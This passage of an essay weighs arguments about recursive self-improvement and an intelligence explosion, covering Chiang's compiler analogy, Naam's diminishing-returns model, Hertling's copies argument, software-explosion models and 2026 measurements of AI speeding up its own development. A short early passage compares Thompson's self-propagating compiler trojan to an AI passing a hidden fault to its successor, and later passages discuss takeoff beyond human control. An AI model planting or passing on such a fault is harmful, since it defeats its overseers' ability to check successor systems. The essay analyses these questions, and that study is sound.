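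A compiler is itself a program, so another compiler must have translated its source code. Chiang starts with a poor one, CompilerZero, which runs slowly and produces slow programs. You write the source code for a better compiler, with clever rules for producing fast programs, and use CompilerZero to translate it into CompilerOne. CompilerOne follows your rules, so the programs it produces are fast, but it runs slowly because CompilerZero translated it. You then feed CompilerOne its own source code. It applies your rules to that code and produces CompilerTwo, which follows the same rules and runs fast.

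Suppose that a slow compiler needs ten minutes for a job that a fast one does in five:

| Compiler | Translated by | Time for the job | Programs it produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompilerZero | an older compiler | 10 minutes | slow |
| CompilerOne | CompilerZero | 10 minutes | fast |
| CompilerTwo | CompilerOne | 5 minutes | fast |
| Another round | CompilerTwo | 5 minutes | fast |

The last row is another copy of CompilerTwo. All of the compiler's rules for fast translation are in the source code you wrote, and translating it again adds no new ones. To get a still faster compiler, someone has to think of better rules. Programmers have used this trick since the 1960s, and compilers have become far better since then, but Chiang points out that people made all of that progress.

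Chiang's compiler example shows that a program can improve itself without any runaway, though people often talk as if one led to the other. However, a compiler stops improving after one round because it can't rewrite its own rules, which Good's machine can do by definition. The example therefore applies to a system that keeps rerunning a fixed procedure, and much less well to one that can write new source code.

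*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* uses the compiler comparison for a different reason. A programmer can hide a malicious instruction in a compiler so that it inserts itself into every later compiler, even though the source code looks harmless. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this trick in 1984. An AI that helps to build the next one might pass on a fault in a similar way.

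### Programs that speed up their own training

AI systems can now write code, including the code that trains AI systems. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported how much different models sped up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

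These gains don't multiply, because both models started from the same code and the second didn't build on the first's work. Mythos Preview is also unlikely to make its own result another 52 times faster. Training a given network by a given method takes a certain amount of arithmetic, and once the code wastes very little time on anything else, there isn't much left to remove. In this respect the task resembles the compiler. But CompilerTwo optimizes code no better than CompilerOne did, whereas each new Claude model got more out of the same starting code.

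Walsh considered a similar distinction one of the strongest arguments against the singularity. He wrote that being good at a task is not the same as being able to get better at it. The networks of 2016 were learning to recognise speech, but this did nothing to improve deep learning, which advanced only when people worked on it. The distinction held for speech recognition, but it holds less well when the task is improving the code that trains the next model.

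If a laboratory could make its main training run 52 times as fast, it could do 52 times as much training on the same chips. Under the formula from 2020, this would reduce its model's prediction error by about 18 percent, which is a large but one-time gain. Experts have also already put a lot of work into laboratories' real training code, so there is less waste to find.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, gives an idea of how much less. It uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, runs an automatic test on each version, and keeps the best ones as starting points for more changes. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. If that piece took up a share $s$ of the training time, the saving was

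$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,s,$$

and for this to equal 1 percent, $s$ must be about 5 percent. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore have saved only 5 percent. It would take about 69 separate savings of 1 percent to halve the training time.

AlphaEvolve helped train the kind of model it runs on, so this was literally recursive self-improvement. But 1 percent more training lowers the prediction error by about 0.05 percent, which is very unlikely to make the next AlphaEvolve any better at finding the next saving.

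Each speed-up is a one-off gain, much as Chiang would expect, but engineers can keep finding them for a long time. Once they fix the slowest part of a program, another part becomes the slowest, and new chips and new kinds of network bring new code to improve. Whether the gains come faster or slower over time depends on how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find, which is Naam's subject.

Machines have also caught up in an area where Chiang said people had the advantage. He wrote that programmers sometimes choose the processor's instructions by hand because general-purpose compilers have trouble doing as well. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that DeepMind's AlphaDev searched through such instructions directly and found faster ways to sort data, which programmers now use in real software. The article adds that people still set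 the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a similar view in October 2025. Scientific American quotes him as saying that AI was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", but was not yet self-improving. But eight months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he argued that systems might soon design, build and train more capable successors without human involvement. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that this process could be dangerous if researchers didn't share what they learned about it.

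Anthropic also reported that its engineers now ship 8 times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Chiang's example of the programmer who nearly writes Windows XP is a good response to this figure, because the programmer in the locked room would also produce an enormous amount of code, and Chiang didn't think that would be enough to create a greater intelligence.

### Optimising for every situation at once

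Chiang's compilers also lead him to a more general doubt. The more you know about what a program is for, the better you can optimise it. Halide, for example, is a programming language for image processing and nothing else, and a Halide compiler can match or beat a human expert. But it can't compile itself, because a language for images lacks much of what you need to write a compiler. A general-purpose compiler has to accept anything, including kinds of program that nobody had thought of when its authors wrote it. (The first web browser was one such program in 1990.)

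Chiang sees the same trade-off in AI. A chess program receives chess moves and returns chess moves, which makes it fairly easy to improve. If you don't know what a program will face or what a correct answer will look like, you don't know what to optimise. He accepts that some improvement is possible, but says an intelligence explosion implies "essentially no limit" to it. He wants arguments for this that don't rely on specialised tasks.

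The usual examples do rely on them. Scientific American illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 played the board game Go against itself millions of times. Within days it could beat earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so there was always a clear measure of what counted as better.

But language models have shown an indirect way to optimise for generality. Predicting text is a narrow goal, and a program can measure success at it exactly. The text covers nearly everything people write about, so a network that gets better at predicting it also gets better at translating, programming and explaining tax law. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* argued in reply to Chiang that generality is a statistical matter, which an outside observer can test for and train toward without building a theory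 of it into the machine. Chiang's description fitted the programs that had made headlines at chess and *Jeopardy!*, but it did not fit GPT-3, which existed by 2021.

Chiang also asks too much of his opponents when he demands optimisation without limit. Replying to a different argument, made by Naam, Branwen pointed out that neither Good's argument nor Vinge's requires intelligence to increase forever. If the improvements stop at a level far above ours, the consequences for us are much the same.

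No one knows where they would stop. Walsh lists some possible ceilings, including the speed of light and Dunbar's number, an apparent limit of between 100 and 250 on the stable relationships a person can maintain. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, or that the limit is far beyond us. That seems right to me, and it leaves both Chiang and the believers without much of an argument on this point.

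### Newton, Watson and Crick

Chiang accepts one kind of recursive self-improvement, that of whole civilisations. People born ten thousand years ago were probably as intelligent as people born today, but we have their inventions and those of everyone since. Some of these inventions are tools for thinking. Arabic numerals, for example, make multiplying 47 by 23 much easier than it is in Roman numerals. Using them doesn't make a person more intelligent, just as using a wrench instead of pliers doesn't make a person stronger. Better tools also help people invent even better ones. Inventing calculus didn't make Newton more intelligent, and other people got most of the benefit.

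Chiang concludes that a single machine thinking for a century in isolation is a poor way to get breakthroughs. James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after they published the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people invented DNA sequencing and a cheap way to copy DNA. Speeding up Watson and Crick a hundredfold would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

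Chiang considers the possibility that machines might replace the biologists, and thinks it would take a huge number of them. Only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, so you might have to create several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one physicist. On that basis, a team of a thousand physicists would take several million AIs, and matching the innovation of the whole human race might take close to eight billion.

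This is the weakest calculation in the essay. A society has to raise thousands of children for each physicist because it can't copy physicists. Once a developer has one program that does physics at that level, it can run 999 more for only the cost of the computers. Chiang could answer that a thousand copies of one physicist would have the same blind spots, and that science needs people who think differently from one another. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that science would need eight billion of them.

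In *Until Its Time Comes*, the science fiction writer Jetse de Vries (2021) agreed with most of Chiang's essay but thought its argument failed because it assumed that an AI would work alone. He argued that search engines are in constant contact with their users, neural networks take in data from any available source, and AI develops alongside the rest of civilisation. He also used the point about collective effort against Pugh's remark, arguing that humanity as a whole may come to understand the brain even if no single person can. He compared the pursuit of human-level AI to the Manhattan Project, with companies all over the world taking part.

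De Vries didn't expect self-improvement to produce a singularity either. He thought computers wouldn't make themselves smarter because they lacked self-awareness and a flexible language. Five years later, it is hard to argue that they still lack a flexible language.

His main objection is a good one, and it changes what Chiang's argument proves. An AI laboratory is a small civilisation, with thousands of researchers, a shared body of code and a growing number of programs that contribute to it. Even if no program in it ever makes itself smarter, the laboratory could still produce smarter programs at an increasing rate, which is all Vinge's forecast requires.

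Chiang ends by saying that human intelligence will never be "left far behind" and that the species' fate will depend on human decisions. Neither conclusion follows from the claim that civilisations improve themselves, because a civilisation might keep improving while people contribute less and less. For these conclusions he relied on another premise, that we were a long way from even one human-equivalent AI, which has become dated faster than anything else in the essay.

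### A fast dog and a very large notebook

Vinge had doubts about speed as early as 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". Walsh borrowed the example for his case against the singularity, arguing that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Vinge had used it to argue that a human mind running very fast would be only weakly superhuman. He thought the future would belong to "strong superhumanity", meaning minds that differ from ours in more than speed. He also remarked that the dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind first.

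He later described a much wider gap, telling an interviewer in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* that events after the singularity will be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

The Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan, a former programmer with a degree in mathematics, doesn't believe in any such gap. In his *Aurealis* interview with Blackford (2009), he based this view on Turing completeness, an idea from computer science. Once a computer can perform a few basic operations, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Egan's 1988 Amiga could in principle do whatever his 2008 iMac did, if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He made an exception only for reacting to outside events as they happen.

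He suspected that something similar is true of minds. Other beings may think faster or know more, but anyone who has mastered abstract reasoning has the same general-purpose tools. If we met aliens from a culture a billion years old, we could understand whatever they told us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

Egan was also skeptical of the intelligence explosion. Some transhumanists hoped to write a "seed AI" that would rewrite itself until it was practically omnipotent. He agreed that this didn't obviously break any law of physics or logic, but thought people who considered it overwhelmingly likely were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

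Blackford posted the passage about minds on his blog, as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), and several readers objected to it. One wrote that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they ought to be able to understand us. Another thought that grasping a complicated relationship means holding many parts of it in mind at once, which a small working memory can't do however long it takes. A third compared the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka, which run on the same hardware. Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, so Chessmaster would score about one point in eleven games against it on average.

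The same reader also pointed out that his time was limited, an objection that Branwen develops. An ant with billions of years and "galaxies of notebooks" might come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed, and the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. Egan's argument could require a great deal of patience. A high-end AI chip performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a person working with pencil and paper, at one operation a second and without sleep, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work.

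Branwen also wrote a parable in which two *C. elegans* worms, the species Chiang uses, debate whether there could be "transworms" with thousands or even millions of neurons. The sceptical worm replies that 302 neurons can compute anything a transworm could, and that extra neurons would bring diminishing returns. A week later a developer buys the farm, and a steamroller flattens their compost heap.

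Egan's argument deserves more consideration than the worm example does. People understand hard things through explanations that leave out nearly all the steps, and Egan wasn't proposing that we trace an alien's thoughts one operation at a time. Physics students learn in a term what took Einstein ten years. Terence Tao's use of AI to understand the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is good evidence that we can follow results we didn't find ourselves, at least in mathematics and with help from an explainer.

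Vinge's forecast could still come true even if Egan is right about this, because Egan's claim is about what people could eventually understand and Vinge's is about what they can foresee. A beginner at chess can follow a grandmaster's winning moves afterwards if someone explains them, but that doesn't help the beginner during the game.

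## Naam's argument: each step up costs more than the last

Ramez Naam objects to the idea of a hard takeoff by arguing that a smarter designer also faces a harder job. He grants that people can build digital minds and that those minds may design others. But if the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than the designer's ability, each generation will bring a smaller improvement than the last. Naam made this argument in his two 2014 posts on Stross's blog and returned to it in 2026 with data from the AI laboratories.

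### Twice as clever, four times as hard

Naam began with chemistry, writing that molecules are still hard to simulate even though chemists have used computers since the 1950s and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then. An exact simulation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, but even the fastest scale as $N^2$, so a system twice as large takes four times the computation. Naam then asked, "by analogy", what would happen if designing intelligence were also an $N^2$ problem.

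His second post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", made the model more precise with a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reproduces the chart's caption, in which intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a designer of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. This partly answers Sterling's complaint that nobody defines intelligence, because a mind of intelligence 2 does twice as much AI research as a mind of intelligence 1.

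Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence $I$ takes effort proportional to $I^k$, and that every generation gets the same amount of time. A designer of intelligence 1 can make a 2, so it can supply $2^k$ units of effort in that time. A designer of intelligence $I$ supplies $I$ times as much. The mind it makes, $I'$, therefore satisfies

$$(I')^k = 2^k I, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I' = 2\,I^{1/k}.$$

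If $k = 1$, each generation is twice as intelligent as the last. If $k = 2$, the designer's intelligence counts only by its square root, and the gains shrink. They stop altogether at the level where a mind can do no better than reproduce itself. Setting $I' = I$ gives

$$I_{\max} = 2^{k/(k-1)}.$$

| $k$ | Successive generations | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| 1.1 | 1, 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
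| 1.5 | 1, 2, 3.17, 4.32, 5.31 | 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam concluded from Baumbart's curves that "almost any non-linear difficulty" prevents a runaway. Every $k$ above 1 does produce a ceiling, but the ceilings differ greatly. At $k = 1.1$, the tenth new generation is about 108 times as intelligent as the original designer, with much more growth to come. The eventual ceiling would do little to reassure people living through that growth.

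Naam's conclusion that there will be no takeoff therefore depends on $k$ being well above 1, and he had no measurement of $k$. He took the value 2 from chemistry, where $N$ is the size of the system a chemist wants to simulate. The computation needed to simulate a larger molecule isn't evidence of how hard it is to design a more intelligent mind.

Naam's numbers changed between versions. In the post on Stross's blog, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Naam seems to have taken the square root of the designer's intelligence, since the square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70 percent of 2. By that rule, a team of intelligence 1 could only build an AI of intelligence 1, but the team in his example had built one of intelligence 2. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen also pointed out that the AI could produce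 an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort by copying itself. The revised post on Naam's website says that the new AI would be 40 percent more intelligent than its maker, the next would gain 19 percent, and the series would top out at an overall doubling. Those figures match the $k = 2$ row above, starting from 2.

Branwen's more serious complaint was that Naam's model imposes a deadline by giving every generation the same resources. A designer that can't double its intelligence in one period could take longer or buy more computers. With $k = 2$, going from 1 to 2 takes one period, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four. Intelligence then has no ceiling and reaches 8 after seven periods. Progress is roughly linear, so this still isn't a hard takeoff. Naam was right that a mind facing this kind of difficulty won't ascend almost instantly, but wrong to think that it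 must stop at 4.

### The fate of the protein example

Branwen's essay mainly addresses a broader argument that he finds behind Naam's. The argument is that most tasks that matter belong to classes of problem that require explosively more computation as they get larger. Everyone can therefore solve only small ones, and the cleverest agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, which don't add up to much even in the long run. Branwen disputes nearly every step of this argument.

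The explosive growth in computation usually applies to finding perfect answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, a standard example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Programmers have solved one case with 85,900 cities exactly, and found a route through 1.9 million that is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. Two agents solving the same kind of problem can also differ in speed by several orders of magnitude if one has better code and specialised chips.

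Small advantages can bring large rewards, too. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 percent in a single game. If it wins each game with that probability, it wins a best-of-five match about 99.8 percent of the time. An advantage that compounds over years, as an investor's does, may start very small and still bring a large reward.

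The replies about speed and approximation bear directly on Naam's model, because they suggest that $k$ could be lower than he thought, or that a machine could improve a great deal before $k$ mattered. The replies about rewards, however, show that a machine might transform the world without runaway self-improvement. Naam could accept that, since he had called digital minds a big deal himself.

Naam listed protein folding among the stubbornly hard problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. In late 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper,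 shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. It didn't solve the Schrödinger equation or simulate the folding. The difficulty Naam described was real, but it applied to one method, and AlphaFold 2 avoided it by using another. An exponent that fits decades of steady progress can't predict a change of method like this one.

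Still, the example partly supports his argument. The network needed data that people had collected slowly, with X-ray crystallography and similar techniques, and a fast mind in a data centre would have struggled without it. Simulating what a drug does inside the body, another problem on Naam's list, remains hard.

### Intel as a superhuman designer

Naam's second argument is that corporations already have far more than human intelligence and already work on increasing it. His favourite example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors ran better design software, which helped produce the next generation. This loop helped drive Moore's law, but the time between doublings stayed about the same.

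He added that the first AI smarter than a person wouldn't be smarter than everyone who had contributed to it, including the people who developed the chip-making techniques and metallurgy. Instead of taking over the world, it might get "good job offers" from one of the organisations involved.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that keeping up the steady pace of Moore's law took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine. The philosopher David Thorstad uses their work in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that if ideas keep getting harder to find, a self-improving machine needs to put in more and more effort just to maintain its pace. He also points out that enormous increases in computing power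 have often produced only modest, steady gains in performance, for instance at chess.

These findings support Naam's general view but weaken his Intel example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus came with about five doublings of transistors, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.2. A designer whose own ability improved that easily would enter runaway growth almost at once. This value of $k$ is rough because it is based on research effort per year instead of the total to date.

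Intel's researchers were people, so putting twice as many transistors on a chip didn't give the company twice as many researchers. The research effort behind Moore's law grew by around 7 percent a year, as fast as companies could hire and train people and find the money to pay them. The example shows that a feedback loop that depends on people can move only as fast as they do. The loop in an intelligence explosion wouldn't depend on people, so Intel's history is weak evidence of what would happen in one.

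### Hertling's civilisation of copies

William Hertling, in his reply to Naam, agreed that there would be no hard takeoff and gave another reason. A new AI would have to test its ideas for improving itself. If it had 1,000 ideas, and each needed 10 hours of training and 2 hours of checks to make sure nothing else got worse, one round would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. Hertling thought the AI couldn't save much time by running the tests in parallel, because the first such AI would probably need 10,000 computers just to run.

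Hertling disagreed with Naam about what would follow the first AI. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI would need only 100 computers ten years later and a single computer ten years after that. Hertling compared this to chess. Perhaps a few thousand people play very strongly, but hundreds of millions of computers can run a program that beats them all. Twenty years after the first AI, there could be a whole civilisation of them, each running faster than a human mind. None would need to be cleverer than the first. Hertling thought the result would be unknowable and probably out of our control, which he called "very much a singularity".

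This is a better objection to Naam's job-offer scenario than any argument about exponents. One new mind of human ability may add no more than another employee would, but 10,000 copies of it can do the work of a whole company. Hertling was too cautious about the timing, because a developer can run many copies of a language model the day its training ends. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours and says they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent would have to work continuously for about a century to put in the same hours.

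Hertling also worried about the effect of arguments like Naam's. He accepted that the singularity might be a hundred years away instead of twenty or thirty, but he thought people who believed this would do less to reduce the risks. He thought agreeing on even a modest chance would encourage work on safety.

### When each generation keeps what the last one learned

Naam's equation is also odd in that each generation designs its successor from scratch, doing the full $I^k$ of work each time. Real researchers start from what is already known and only have to work out the rest.

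If they do, the $k = 2$ series becomes 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72 and so on, even with the same deadline for every generation. It goes on rising by more than 1 each time and never levels off. When knowledge accumulates, a $k$ above 1 produces slower and slower doublings, but no ceiling. (Physics may still impose one, of course.)

Economists usually describe this with the returns to research, $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, $r$ is 1 if doubling the research effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. If we measure intelligence by how much research a fixed set of computers can do, then $r = 1/k$, where $k$ is Naam's exponent. His $N^2$ assumption is equivalent to $r = 0.5$.

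Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If $S$ is software efficiency, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\,2 - 1/r},$$

and each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before.

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (first doubling = 1) |
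| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | takes twice as long | 1,023 |
| 0.91 | takes 7% longer | 13.9 |
| 1 | takes the same time | 10 |
| 1.2 | takes 11% less time | 6.3 |
| 2 | takes 29% less time | 3.3 |

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses the researcher Tom Davidson's terms, calling the outcome above 1 a "software singularity" and the outcome below 1 a "software fizzle". Above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in finite time. In practice, the returns would get worse before then, and the singularity would turn into a fizzle.

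But the table also suggests that people can make too much of whether $r$ is above or below 1. Progress fizzles at an $r$ of 0.91, but it still reaches a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) in only a little over twice the time it takes at an $r$ of 1.2, where progress explodes. If the first doubling takes three months, that is about three and a half years instead of one and a half. "No takeoff" is reassuring only if $r$ is clearly below 1, say near the 0.5 Naam assumed.

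Nobody knows what $r$ is for AI research. Past estimates for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Daniel Eth reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, and concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Forethought later simulated the loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Its model separates two things that people often confuse: how much faster progress becomes when AI takes over the research, and the returns to research, which determine whether progress then accelerates or slows. Progress at a laboratory could therefore slow down even after a big initial speed-up.

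The models also assume that improvement is continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a better AI can't contribute to research until it is finished. He calls the length of one cycle of improvement the generation time. For growth to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many generations must occur before then, so the generation time must shrink rapidly toward zero. Otherwise growth may be faster than exponential, but it will never become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are. Hertling's year and a half of testing was a rough version of the same objection.

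Ord adds that these models aren't strictly about an intelligence explosion. They describe software that gets cheaper to run, so a laboratory can run more AI researchers of the same ability. He treats this as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. Hertling had likewise assumed no increase in intelligence.

### What the laboratories have measured

By 2026 AI had begun to do some of the research, so Naam no longer had to argue by analogy with chemistry. Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its programming tool Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to judge who was leading. They measure AI's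 share of the work, which can rise a lot without speeding up the work, for example if everyone is waiting for the same experiments to finish.

Naam looked for better evidence that month, in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog. He didn't doubt that AI was helping to improve AI, and he expected fully autonomous self-improvement eventually. (People use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from better programming tools to a godlike machine, and Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* points readers to Tom Cunningham's guide to the various meanings.) But he argued that even full autonomy wouldn't cause runaway improvement unless the returns were much better than those he could see.

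Much of Naam's evidence came from OpenAI, which had published how often its models finished real research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. At the same success rate, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, on programming tasks with checkable answers. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, had implied around 11 hours by July. Naam granted that the tasks and some of the models were different, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a 44-fold gap between 15 minutes and 11 hours.

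In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the success rate of the company's agents had risen between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on two- to four-hour research tasks, and from 13 to 35 percent on four- to eight-hour tasks. These are also the company's own estimates, and they vary with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. Naam replied the same month, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon was still growing much more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap was widening. Both can be right, because an agent that finishes half its long tasks is much more useful than before but still can't complete hundreds of them in sequence unsupervised.

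The figure closest to Naam's old argument concerns the cost of getting more work done. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, as he recalls in a sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). If output grows as a power of input, the exponent is

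$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 124} \approx 0.1,$$

and doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. That is a dismal return, though it isn't a measurement of $r$. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can't run many more of them however hard its agents think. It might choose better ones, which a count of experiments doesn't show.

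From data like these, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. On the simplest reading, a 10 percent improvement in AI now leads to a further improvement of 1 to 2 percent, which leads to a still smaller one. Together these gains add up to between 11 and 12.5 percent, so the loop adds modestly to the progress driven by people and money. Naam called the estimate tentative and said he could easily be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

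In his sequel, Naam takes up Hertling's point about copies. He agrees that more agents can solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, adding agents helps much less with harder problems, and the benefit often fades very quickly. He contrasts this with the assumptions in models of an explosion. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which would mean that researchers make one another more productive as their numbers grow. In Ord's account of the economic models, by contrast, doubling the researchers at best doubles progress and usually does less, because they duplicate each other's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar point about agents and connects it to the "complexity brake"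 that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen described, in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

The experiments are inconclusive, as Naam himself says, because there are few of them and most involve groups of agents working on a set problem. Research also includes finding the problem, which most of these experiments don't test.

### A doubled pace

On 5 November 2026 METR published the best evidence so far of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data and staff from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times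 the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This superseded what Anthropic had said weeks before. In September it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and then of about 1.7 times, in its documents for two recent models. METR's number is higher partly because it counted models that Anthropic hadn't released, so the three figures don't show the pace rising from week to week.

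METR was confident that the company hadn't got there by increasing its training computation more quickly than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If we simply take 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. People were still in charge of the research and mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

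Naam had seen no sign of acceleration in September, and the evidence has since moved against him on that point, at least at one company. His main claim has held up better. METR measured something like the initial speed-up in Forethought's model, and a doubled pace is compatible with an $r$ above or below 1. Staff polls offer him some support. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive. If that were true, 12 times the work was producing less than twice the progress, a steeply diminishing return. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report showed little, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

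The doubling is also open to doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that some researchers at rival laboratories criticised the study's lack of rigour or thought that growing spending on computers explained Anthropic's progress. METR's finding about computation rules out a faster increase in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. But training computation was still increasing, and an explosion in Forethought's sense has to continue without that growth.

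Economists and AI commentators disagree in much the same way as Naam and his critics did in 2014. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, at which models improved suddenly, in that a laboratory can check the results and let the model practise thousands of times. He expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, but Garicano and Imas doubt how much progress the extra work would produce.

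METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it wasn't confident of this and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that it made METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster.

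## Stross and Naam on mind uploading

A working upload would make several of the earlier objections irrelevant, because nobody would have to design a mind, and the upload would have human motives whether or not a buyer wanted them. Stross and Naam both accept that mind uploading may be possible. Stross thinks it would set off a religious war and that uploaded people would still depend on bodies. Naam thinks a brain is harder to read and to simulate faithfully than enthusiasts suppose.

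### The soul dilemma

In his 2011 essay, Stross writes that uploading "is not obviously impossible unless you are a crude mind/body dualist", someone who believes the mind is a separate substance from the body. But he thinks uploading implicitly refutes the doctrine of the immortal soul, and that believers would fight to keep believing that their dead relatives are in heaven. He expects a fiercer argument than the one over abortion, and "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading becomes widespread.

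A reader on CodeProject couldn't see how a computer program would refute a doctrine about souls. A reply that is evidently by Stross gave two options:

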